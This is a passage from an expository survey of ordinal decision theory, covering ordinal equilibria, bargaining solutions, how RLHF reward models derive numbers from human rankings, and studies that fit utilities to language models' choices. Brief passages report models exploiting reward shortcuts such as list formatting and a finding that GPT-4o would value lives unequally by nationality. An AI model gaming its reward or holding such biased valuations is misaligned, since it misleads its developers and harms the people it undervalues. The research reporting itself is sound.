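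The players could rank such gambles directly, but Pieroth and Bichler object that there may be very many to rank. They prefer to assign probabilities to the utility functions a player might have, which takes more information than a ranking. Other researchers have tried to define equilibria from rankings alone. According to *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer conjectured that nobody could define a mixed Nash equilibrium this way, and proposed a different kind of equilibrium.

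### A threat that works for every utility function

In Conitzer's proposal, each player can let a neutral mediator choose their action. The mediator announces the lottery over combinations of actions that it will use if everyone accepts and, for each player, how it will make the others act if that player refuses. The equilibrium is *robust* if no player would gain by refusing under any utilities that fit the rankings. By the stochastic dominance theorem, this requires the mediator's lottery to dominate every lottery that a player could get by refusing.

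We can try this on the earlier game whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed, treating the numbers as ranks:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the mediator makes Column play Left and tosses a fair coin to choose Row's action. If one player refuses, the mediator tosses a fair coin to choose the other player's action.

- Row gets 3 or 1 with equal chances. Refusing and playing Up would give 3 or 0, and refusing and playing Down would give 1 or 2. The mediator's lottery dominates both.
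- Column gets 0 or 1 with equal chances, and would get the same lottery by refusing.

Squaring Row's payoffs changed the ordinary mixed equilibrium but doesn't affect this arrangement. The arrangement depends on the threat, because Row would always play Up if Column were certain to play Left. In a repeated game, the players can carry out such threats themselves by punishing anyone who departs from the agreed pattern.

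Some games have no robust equilibrium. Suppose Column starts to like (Up, Left) slightly less than (Down, Right), and nothing else changes.

1. Column can always avoid (Up, Left) by playing Right. A Column who cared about little else would refuse any lottery that included it, so the mediator can't use it.
2. (Up, Left) is also Row's favourite outcome. A Row who cared about little else would refuse if the threat left any chance of it. The threat must therefore be that Column always plays Right.
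3. Row can respond to this threat with Down and get 2 for sure. The mediator must match that, and can do so only by always choosing (Down, Right).
4. Column would then be certain to get one of the two outcomes it dislikes. By refusing, it would have at least an even chance of a better one.

### Commitments on an ordered scale

In *Equilibria in Ordinal Games*, Ben Amor, Fargier and Sabbadin (2017) replace probabilities with levels on an ordered scale. Each player assigns a level to each of their actions, with at least one action at the top. The level represents both how plausible the action is to the other players and how willing the player still is to choose it. A combination of actions is as plausible as its least plausible action. Players judge their prospects by the pessimistic utility described earlier, which sets a higher floor for less plausible outcomes. In equilibrium, no player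 can raise their pessimistic utility by changing their own levels.

In one example, an established firm and a newcomer each choose packaging X or Y for similar products. The established firm wants the packaging to match and the newcomer wants it to differ. Outcomes and plausibility share a scale from 0 to 4, so a combination with plausibility t has a floor of 4 − t.

| | Newcomer chooses X | Newcomer chooses Y |
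|---|---|---|
| Established firm chooses X | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Established firm chooses Y | 1, 3 | 2, 0 |

Suppose both firms start with both packagings at level 4. The newcomer's pessimistic utility is 0, because both firms might choose Y. If the newcomer lowers Y to level 2, every combination in which it chooses Y has a floor of 2, and its utility rises to 2. The established firm can then raise its own utility from 1 to 2 by lowering Y to level 2 as well. Neither firm can now improve. (Ben Amor and colleagues stop with the newcomer's Y at level 3 and the established firm's at 4. But the newcomer's utility is then only 1 and could still rise to 2, so this doesn't meet their definition of an equilibrium.)

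Every game of this kind has a possibilistic equilibrium, and Ben Amor and colleagues show that a computer can find one in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the game's size. They interpret the equilibrium as the result of a negotiation over commitments, since the levels don't measure how often anyone will choose an action.

The equilibrium can be uninformative, though. Suppose each player has two actions, and one player wins if the actions match while the other wins if they differ. With only two levels, winning and losing, the only equilibrium leaves both actions fully plausible for both players and gives each the lowest utility. Like the pessimistic utility, the method also needs a common scale for plausibility and value.

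### Treating the opponent's actions as voters

Gemp and colleagues keep ordinary probabilities and change the definition of a best response. Their players need only rank their own actions for each combination of actions that the others might choose. The players don't have to compare outcomes across those combinations, so they need even less information than a ranking of all outcomes. The best response is then the result of an election:

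1. Each combination of the others' actions supplies a ballot, which ranks the player's own actions against that combination.
2. The ballot's weight is the probability of the combination.
3. A voting rule selects one or more winning actions, or a lottery over actions. If several actions tie, any mixture of them is a best response.

In a *context-ordinal equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response in this sense.

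Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%. Under the *Borda* rule with three actions, each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third.

| Opponent's action | Weight | Points for rock | Points for paper | Points for scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
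| Scissors | 0.45 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 1.15 | 0.80 | 1.05 |

Rock is therefore the best response. Maximising expected utility also selects rock if a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, because each outcome's Borda points equal its payoff plus 1.

A different voting rule can give a different answer. On these ballots, paper beats rock with 55% of the weight, rock beats scissors with 70%, and scissors beats paper with 75%, a cycle of the kind that caused problems for the lifting rule. The *maximal lottery* rule chooses at random, with probabilities such that no alternative would beat the lottery on average in pairwise votes. Here the probabilities are 0.5 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.1 for scissors.

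### When an equilibrium exists, and how hard it is to find

Gemp and colleagues use Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem to show that an equilibrium exists if three conditions hold. First, every player must always have at least one best response. Second, any mixture of best responses must also be a best response. Third, if the other players' strategies approach a limit and a player's best responses to them also approach a limit, the second limit must be a best response to the first. Borda and maximal lotteries satisfy the third condition.

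The game in the first table shows why the condition matters. Suppose Row follows the ballot for Left whenever Column has any chance of playing Left, and Column follows the ballot for Up whenever Row has any chance of playing Up. If Column has any chance of playing Left, Row plays Up for certain, so Column must play Right for certain, which is a contradiction. If Column is certain to play Right, Row plays Down for certain, so Column should play Left. No pair of strategies is stable, because a ballot with any positive weight, however small, can determine a player's choice, but it has no influence when its weight is zero.

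Finding an equilibrium can be hard. Under Borda, a context-ordinal game becomes an ordinary game with the points as payoffs. Ordinary two-player games are easy to solve if they are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Gemp and colleagues give an example in which one player chooses an AI agent and the other, with opposed aims, chooses a task, but the Borda points don't form a zero-sum game even after rescaling. This example rules out the usual zero-sum shortcut, but it doesn't prove their conclusion that no polynomial-time method can find these equilibria. Researchers know of no such method for ordinary two-player games in general either. With maximal lotteries, finding an equilibrium requires solving a system of quadratic equations even when the actions with positive probability are known, and solving such systems is NP-hard in general.

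### Does the voting rule bring the numbers back?

Suppose the player in rock-paper-scissors can also use blunt scissors, which are always slightly worse than ordinary scissors and rank directly below them on every ballot. With four actions, Borda gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Blunt scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total without blunt scissors | 1.15 | 0.80 | 1.05 | |
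| Total with blunt scissors | 1.85 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 1.05 |

The best response changes from rock to scissors, although the opponent's strategy and the ranking of the original three actions stay the same. Scissors gain a point on every ballot because blunt scissors always rank below them. Rock gains a point only when the opponent plays rock or scissors, which happens 70% of the time.

Borda therefore uses cardinal utilities. It takes the gap between two actions to be one more than the number of actions ranked between them, so the gap depends on which actions are available. Order-preserving transformations of the payoffs can't change the points, even if we use a different transformation for each of the opponent's actions. But Borda avoids cycles by giving up the part of Fargier and Perny's axiom under which a third option must make no difference to the comparison between two others.

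Maximal lotteries don't have this problem. Adding blunt scissors doesn't change the lottery, because it depends only on how the actions compare in pairs. But it still treats every improvement as equally important, which can make players reckless.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would rather go straight if the other swerves and swerve if the other goes straight. With only two actions, Borda and maximal lotteries both follow the majority, so in the context-ordinal mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight half the time and they crash a quarter of the time. Gemp and colleagues compare this with a version that has numerical payoffs of 1 for going straight while the other swerves, 3/4 if both swerve, 1/2 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. In the ordinary mixed equilibrium of that version, each driver goes straight a third of the time. If a crash is worth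 −100 instead, this falls to about one time in 400, but the context-ordinal probability is still one half.

### Ranking AI agents and electing a leader

Gemp and colleagues tried their method on the scores of AI agents that play Atari games. One player chooses an agent and the other chooses a game. An ordinary equilibrium requires scores from different games to be on a common numerical scale. The researchers instead gave each agent one of four grades on each game, by quartile, and used a voting rule that works with grades. They approximated the equilibrium with a learning algorithm in which each player repeatedly responds to the other's past choices.

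An agent called Rainbow came out strongest, even though the second player chose the games adversarially. Earlier researchers had found that nine voting rules put Rainbow first when every game counted equally. The new result is therefore stronger evidence that Rainbow is robust than that this method ranks agents better than other methods do.

The second study used data from 115 online elections, in which groups of four people (460 in total) chose a leader for a task called Lost at Sea. The leader's quiz score determined the group's payment. Each person rated their willingness to lead from 0 to 10 and ranked the other three members. The two most willing people entered a runoff decided by the other two members' votes. Ties were broken at random. Separately, participants ranked all the possible winners, including themselves.

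A participant could combine any of 11 willingness ratings with any of six rankings, for 66 possible actions. Using maximal lotteries, Gemp and colleagues found that about 30% of the elections were in equilibrium. In the rest, at least one person could have done better by their own ranking. For example, a participant with the pseudonym Koala ranked themselves third but declared a high willingness to lead, and won. A lower rating would have produced a runoff between Koala's two favourites.

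The researchers suggest that people weren't voting optimally given their stated preferences. But the participants couldn't see one another's ballots, so a choice that looks wrong in hindsight may have been sensible at the time. The estimates also rely on random sampling and can produce false positives. In Koala's election, they flagged another participant who would have gained nothing from the suggested change, so the true share of elections in equilibrium may be above 30%.

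### Dividing gains between two players

Bargainers don't have to randomise, but two well-known ways of dividing their gains still use numerical utilities. In 1950 John Nash described a two-player bargaining problem by the pairs of utilities that the players could agree on and the pair they would get if they failed to agree. A *bargaining solution* selects one pair for every such problem. Nash's own solution maximises the product of the players' gains over disagreement. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's solution gives each player the same fraction of that player's largest possible gain.

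Zhang and Zhang (2008), in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*, use the example of two people dividing a cake. Player A's utility is A's share, player B's utility is the square of B's share, and both get 0 if they disagree. Nash's solution gives B about 67% of the cake and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives B about 62%. If we replace B's utilities with their square roots, B ranks the shares as before, but both solutions now give each player half. Under either solution, B benefits from being less risk-averse.

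An *ordinal* solution would select the same agreement after any order-preserving transformation of each player's utilities, with a different transformation allowed for each player. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that no satisfactory solution for two players can do this. Suppose the players can reach any pair of non-negative utilities (u, v) with u + v at most 1, and get (0, 0) if they disagree. Now transform the utilities as follows:

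u becomes u², and v becomes 1 − (1 − v)²

Both functions are strictly increasing between 0 and 1. On the line u + v = 1, we have 1 − v = u, so the pair (u, 1 − u) becomes (u², 1 − u²), which is on the same line. The disagreement point doesn't move, and the set of feasible pairs as a whole is the same as before. The solution must therefore select the same pair of numbers in both problems. But to select the same agreement, it must also replace u with u², so

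u = u², which means u = 0 or u = 1

An equal split fails because the transformation changes (1/2, 1/2) to (1/4, 3/4). If the players use up all the available gains, one of them must get everything. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining*, says this leaves only dictatorial rules. Safra and Samet, in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, list two other outcomes that the transformation leaves unchanged, though neither is helpful: disagreement, and giving both players their maximum, which is infeasible.

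The proof relies on transforming the two players' utilities differently. If the utilities are on a common scale, we can choose the efficient pair in which they are equal, and applying any increasing function to both preserves that choice. A common scale again allows comparisons that the stronger form of ordinal invariance rules out, here between people instead of states.

Bargainers can also use information that the utilities leave out. "Cut the cake in half" refers to the cake, so rescaling utilities doesn't affect it. Zhang and Zhang describe the players' demands in formal logic, with each player ranking demands by how firmly they would defend them. A husband might want a new car and a holiday at home, while his wife wants a holiday overseas and a better kitchen. Both know that they can't take two holidays, and that the car and the overseas trip together would require a loan. The solution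 is designed to include each player's highest-priority demands while keeping the agreement consistent. It requires only the players' rankings of their demands and information about which demands conflict.

### Why a third player helps

For three players, Shapley found an ordinal solution that uses all the available gains and treats the players symmetrically. Researchers now call it the Shapley-Shubik rule. Suppose the three utilities can add up to at most 1, with 0 for everyone if the players disagree. The rule finds the agreement in steps:

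1. Find the levels x, y and z for which any two players can just reach their levels if the third stays at 0. This requires (0, y, z), (x, 0, z) and (x, y, 0) each to add up to 1, so all three levels are 1/2.
2. Repeat the step with 1/2 in place of 0. If one player is at 1/2, the other two can just reach 1/4 each.
3. Repeat it with 1/4, which gives 3/8, then with 3/8, which gives 5/16, and so on. The levels approach 1/3.

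Each step depends only on which combinations of levels the players can just reach, and order-preserving transformations don't affect whether a combination can just be reached. So if a transformation like the one in Shapley's two-player proof leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged, it must also leave the levels in the first step unchanged, since no others meet the condition. The same applies to every later step and to the limit, so the transformation can't change the result.

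With two players, the procedure never settles. If one player stays at 0, the other can reach 1, so the first step moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If one player stays at 1, the other can reach only 0, so the second step returns to (0, 0).

With more than three players, several sets of levels may meet the condition in a step, and Safra and Samet prove that at least one always does. They take each player's lowest level among these sets if the step starts from a feasible point, and the highest if it starts from an infeasible point. Increasing functions preserve which level is lowest and which is highest, so the solution remains ordinal.

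Kıbrıs shows that there are infinitely many ordinally invariant rules for three players, so invariance alone doesn't select the Shapley-Shubik rule. *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* (Kıbrıs, 2004) shows that it is the only such rule that is efficient and symmetric and meets a limited independence condition. Under this condition, removing possible agreements must not change the result as long as the chosen agreement, the disagreement point and the combinations used in the steps above remain available.

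*A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) supports the rule in a different way, with a game in which three players make offers to one another in pairs. As the players get more time to agree, the equilibrium outcome approaches the one the rule selects.

For three people dividing money, the rule always recommends equal shares, however cautious any of them is. Kıbrıs suggested this might help explain why equal division is so common in bargaining experiments, but knew of no such experiments with three people.

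## What can an AI system learn about values from rankings alone?

Companies that train chatbots often know how people rank outcomes but need numbers to train with. Annotators choose the better of two responses that a chatbot's language model produced to the same prompt. Developers fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network that gives each response a score, to many such choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. They call this procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

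Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers look for the rewards that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. If annotators chose A over B 73% of the time, the best-fitting lead for A is 1.

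Annotators usually compare each pair only once, so the network has to estimate these percentages from choices between similar responses. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove that the fitted rewards approach the true ones, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows, provided the formula is correct and some technical conditions hold.

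### Where the cardinal scale comes from

The fitted rewards are cardinal, although no annotator said how much better one response was than another. The sizes of the differences between rewards come from an assumption about why annotators disagree. In Sun and colleagues' version, every response has a true reward, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and chooses the response with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between two biases has a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

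Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 99% of the time. The gap in reward between B and C is then 11.3 times the gap between A and B if the noise is logistic, but 9.2 times if it is normal. It would be hard to tell from the comparisons which noise model is correct, since the two predict that annotators prefer A to C 99.3% and 99.5% of the time, respectively. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model by adding assumptions about distributions.

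If annotators never disagreed, their comparisons could not determine the size of the reward gap between A and B. A wider gap would always make a unanimous preference for A more probable, so no finite gap would fit best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more about rewards than noise-free ones, though this depends on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

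Noise-free rankings of single responses determine the reward only up to an order-preserving transformation. When rewards add up over several steps, rankings of whole sequences can rule out some of these transformations. Rankings of lotteries are more informative. If annotators rank lotteries by expected reward, their rankings determine the reward up to a positive affine transformation, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

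### Choosing a sample or changing the model

Whether the scale of the rewards matters depends on how developers use the reward model. In *best-of-n sampling*, they leave the language model unchanged, generate n responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Suppose the model produces one of three responses with equal probability, and n is 2. Of the nine equally likely pairs of samples, five include the best response and one contains only the worst. The probabilities of keeping the best, middle and worst responses are therefore 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, and changing the rewards doesn't affect them as long as the order stays the same.

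The other common method changes the language model itself. Developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If π₀(y) is the original probability of response y and π(y) is the new one, they maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − γ · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two models are the same and positive otherwise. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty.

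To find the best new model, let w(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/γ) and let Z be the sum of w(y) over all responses. The quantity to maximise then equals

γ · ln Z − γ · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / (w(y)/Z)]

The first term is fixed. The sum in the second term is again a divergence, so it is smallest when π(y) = w(y)/Z. The best model therefore multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r(y)/γ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With γ = 1, our three responses get these probabilities:

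| Rewards | Best of two samples | Penalised maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |

Doubling the rewards from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 is a positive affine transformation, so it would not affect an expected utility maximiser's choices. Under penalised maximisation, it changes the result as much as halving γ would. Penalised maximisation therefore requires more than a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, because the gaps between rewards must be the right size relative to the penalty.

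### When is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call *order consistency*. They propose a simpler alternative to the Bradley-Terry model, a classifier that predicts from one response alone whether it won its comparison. The classifier's score is used as the reward.

The experiments compared classifiers with the Bradley-Terry model in over 12,000 runs, with six language models and two main datasets, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. When the learned rewards were used to pick the best of 500 responses, the classifiers generally did better, although the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

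The argument that only the order of rewards matters is correct for best-of-n sampling with a single reward. The experiments covered only this use, because retraining a language model for every run would have cost too much. The argument does not hold for penalised maximisation, where two reward models that rank outputs the same way can produce very different language models.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) had already treated the choice of transformation as a design decision. Suppose annotators prefer one response to a good reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. People would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. But with Bradley-Terry rewards and γ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10.

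Wang and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that a response beats the reference. This preserves the order of responses to each prompt, but the odds now change by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed rewards gave higher win rates than the raw ones at every distance from the original model. The models also relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists.

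The scale can matter even in best-of-n sampling if developers add two rewards together. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another does so 45% and 99% of the time. Their Bradley-Terry rewards add up to the same total. With the transformed rewards, the first response is clearly better, because its chance of beating the reference on both measures is 0.81 against 0.45, assuming the two judgments are independent. The transformation preserves the ranking on each measure but changes how much a gain on one makes up for a loss on the other.

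### Trading one prompt against another

Trade-offs also arise between prompts. Suppose a new language model is slightly better than the current one on 60% of prompts and far worse on the other 40%. If the gain is 1 unit and the loss is 10, the average change is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 1, the average change is +5.6. Annotators who make no mistakes would prefer the new model's response on 60% of prompts in both cases.

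Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a general version of this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They consider a developer whose preferences between language models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and an algorithm that receives only noise-free comparisons of responses to the same prompt. No such algorithm can always select the developer's favourite from the available models.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model giving the better response to one of them. Two developers could agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree on which prompt matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so the algorithm would have to choose the same model for both, and one developer would get the wrong model. Each developer wants only to satisfy their own preferences, so the difficulty doesn't come from combining the preferences of different people.

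Whitfill and Slocum note that the problem has the same mathematical form as a choice between acts, with prompts as states, responses as outcomes and language models as acts. Choosing the model that wins on more prompts is therefore a version of the lifting rule and can produce the same cycles.

Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues found improved their reward models. If annotators judge all responses on one scale, these comparisons settle some trade-offs. Suppose they rank good medical advice first, a good poem second, a bad poem third and bad medical advice last. The gap between good and bad advice must then be larger than the gap between the poems, because both poems rank between the two pieces of advice. But if bad medical advice ranks above the bad poem, the order doesn't determine which gap is larger.

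### Does noise solve the problem?

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem assumes noise-free answers, so it doesn't directly cover the Bradley-Terry method. Suppose the Bradley-Terry formula holds for the model with small gains of 1 and large losses of 10. Annotators then choose its response 73% of the time on the 60% of prompts where it is better, and almost never on the others. Its win rate is about 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.44, so the noise makes the large losses detectable.

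Whitfill and Slocum reply that how often people prefer a response is a poor guide to how much better it is. Nearly everyone would choose accurate medical advice over dangerous mistakes, and a response without an obvious spelling error over an otherwise identical response that has one, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the two improvements the same size. If the new model's gains are trivial but obvious, its win rate goes back up to about 60%.

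This objection is serious because it applies however many comparisons developers collect. Another of Whitfill and Slocum's arguments is weaker. They asked people how much they would pay for better responses and found that the amounts did not follow a logistic distribution. But the Bradley-Terry formula restricts the noise in each comparison, not how the true gaps vary between pairs of responses.

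### Asking people what an improvement is worth

As an alternative to plain comparisons, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to an annotator, these amounts measure differences in utility on a single scale across all prompts. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 judgments and reported that each judgment took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

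Whitfill and Slocum then adapted *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, to use the amounts. In the first test, annotators compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask which model they preferred overall. The adapted method favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had tried several designs for this test and expanded one that gave promising results.

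They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the annotators' judgments:

| Measure | Comparisons only | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs ranked as the annotators ranked them | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

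As the theory predicts, using the amounts shifted training from style towards substance. But neither method was much better than chance at ranking new pairs, and the benefit of using the amounts depended on the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the method that used the amounts ranked 65% of new pairs correctly and ordinary DPO ranked 50%, but with a stronger penalty both ranked only 34% correctly. In a separate simulation where the amounts contained no errors, using them raised the average reward by 50%.

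Researchers have usually avoided cardinal ratings because they expected them to be noisy, tiring to produce and hard to compare between people. Whitfill and Slocum's data don't remove these worries. Their annotators agreed with one another only about 67% of the time, and nobody had to pay the amounts they stated. A dollar also means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum adjusted for this by dividing each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, but the adjustment also removes any real difference in how much people care about the responses.

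But comparisons are noisy too. Sun and colleagues regarded error rates between 5% and 38% as realistic. If the errors in stated amounts mostly cancel out, a rough measure of importance can be more useful than a precise record of which response was preferred. Developers could also ask annotators to choose between lotteries over responses, which Whitfill and Slocum suggest for future work. The answers would still be rankings, but they would include the trade-offs that comparisons of single responses leave out.

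### When users want different things

Combining comparisons from many people creates a further problem. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley-Terry formula with those utilities multiplied by a number β. A higher β makes choices more consistent. They define a training method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve to the average utility that the method achieves.

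If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Suppose that 1% of the time, a user would choose their worst response over their best one. Then β is about 4.60 and the limit is about 2.34.

Suppose 19% of users give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the remaining 81% give A 0 and every other response 0.1. The first group chooses A over another response 99% of the time, and the second group 39% of the time, so overall A wins half its comparisons. The other responses also win half their comparisons with each other, because everyone is indifferent between them. The comparison data would therefore look the same whichever response was A, and with many responses, a guess at which one is A will almost always be wrong. Yet A has an average utility of 0.19, about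 2.3 times that of any other response.

Here, a preference ten times as strong shifts the probability of a choice by only about four times as much, so the first group's strong preference counts for too little. If developers could link many comparisons from each user, they could estimate every user's utilities and avoid the loss. Noise again helps, since the limit rises as users become more consistent. The limit would be about 4.6 if users chose their worst response over their best only once in 10,000 times.

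*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a language model that no other permitted model would beat more than half the time, which makes it a version of the maximal lottery rule. RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the original model selects the response with the highest Borda score. When β is 4.60, its distortion is above 2.34 but at most about 5.5.

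RLHF can do much worse when there is a limit on how far the model can move. Gölz and colleagues' proof uses three responses, and the following example is similar and has the same β. Suppose 96% of users give C a utility of 1, A a utility of 0.2 and B a utility of 0, while the other 4% care only about B. A beats B in 69% of direct comparisons, but B beats C slightly more often than A does (4.9% against 4.4%) because B's few supporters choose it so reliably. If nearly all the recorded comparisons involve C, the fitted reward will be higher for B than for A.

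Suppose the original model almost never produces C, and the limit prevents developers from changing that. They can only shift probability between A and B, and RLHF shifts it to B. The average utility is then 0.04, when it could have been 0.19. The distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with β.

The example relies on annotators mostly comparing responses that the original model rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the comparisons come from the original model itself. Their results are also worst-case guarantees for a single prompt, so they don't show how much utility existing chatbots lose.

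### Do language models' own choices fit expected utility?

Researchers have also fitted utilities to the choices that language models make. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. They presented the pairs in both orders and fitted Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome an average utility and a variance. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for larger models.

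This accuracy is evidence only about the order of outcomes. The prediction for each pair is the outcome with the higher average utility, and no order-preserving transformation changes which outcome that is. Some of Mazeika and colleagues' other findings also depend mainly on order, such as their estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. An exchange rate like this matches quantities that have equal utility, and an order-preserving transformation keeps those utilities equal, although the researchers used a logarithmic curve to estimate utilities between the quantities they tested.

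Their test with lotteries does concern the scale. They offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and fitted a utility to each one in the same way as for sure outcomes. They then compared each fitted utility with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The two could easily differ, because the scale for sure outcomes came from an assumption about noise, not from attitudes to risk. For example, a model that maximised a quantile would value the $100 lottery exactly as much as one of its two outcomes.

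The average error was smaller for larger models. The same trend held for events whose probabilities the models had to estimate themselves, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. For those events, the correlation between the error and a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.68.

A shrinking error suggests that larger models come closer to expected utility, but the fitted utilities may not predict which of two lotteries a model will choose, because an error that is small on average can still reverse a close choice. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits utilities directly to models' choices between risky and safe options. It warns that researchers need to check that a fitted utility predicts a model's choices well before they use its shape to describe the model's attitude to risk.

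*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) again fitted utilities to pairwise choices, this time from seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, choosing among religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94% of the held-out choices on average and at least 89% for every model and topic. The paper still reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues had also found that fitted utilities matched answers to open-ended questions less closely, such as which painting to save from a fire. Even the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

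## Can an agent plan over time when rewards are only ranked?

Many AI systems make long series of decisions, and their designers usually describe the problem as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes at each step. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards multiplied by powers of a *discount factor* below 1.

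Adding rewards requires a cardinal scale even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose one plan earns 2 and then 2, while another earns 0 and then 3. The first plan is better, by 4 to 3. Cubing every reward keeps the rewards in the same order, but the totals become 16 and 27, so the second plan is now better.

If we cube the totals instead, they become 64 and 27, and the first plan still ranks higher. So a rule can be ordinally invariant when we treat whole histories as outcomes and still depend on the scale of the rewards at each step. We can't tell from the order of 0, 2 and 3 whether getting 3 instead of 2 at one step makes up for getting 0 instead of 2 at another.

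Weng proves in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* that positive affine transformations of the rewards don't change which plan is chosen if all plans have the same length. They can change the choice if some plans end sooner than others. For example, a robot that loses 1 at every step until it reaches an exit prefers a three-step route to a five-step one (−3 against −5). If we add 2 to every reward, the robot prefers the longer route (5 against 3).

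### Planning backwards from the last step

A designer can find the policy with the highest expected total by starting at the last step and working backwards. If Q(s, a) is the best expected total from state s onwards after action a, then

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a)] + Σ p(s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum is over the possible next states s′ and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This is a *Bellman equation*. It works because the best action in each state depends neither on what the agent has already earned nor on what would have happened in other states.

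A quantile of the total usually lacks this property. Suppose a courier earns 0 or 3 in the morning, with equal chances. In the afternoon, the courier can take a safe job that pays 1 or a risky job that pays 4 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise.

| Afternoon plan | Totals and their probabilities | Mean | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 (0.5), 4 (0.5) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Always risky | 0 (0.2), 3 (0.2), 4 (0.3), 7 (0.3) | 3.9 | 3 |
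| Risky after 0, safe after 3 | 0 (0.2), 4 (0.8) | 3.2 | 4 |
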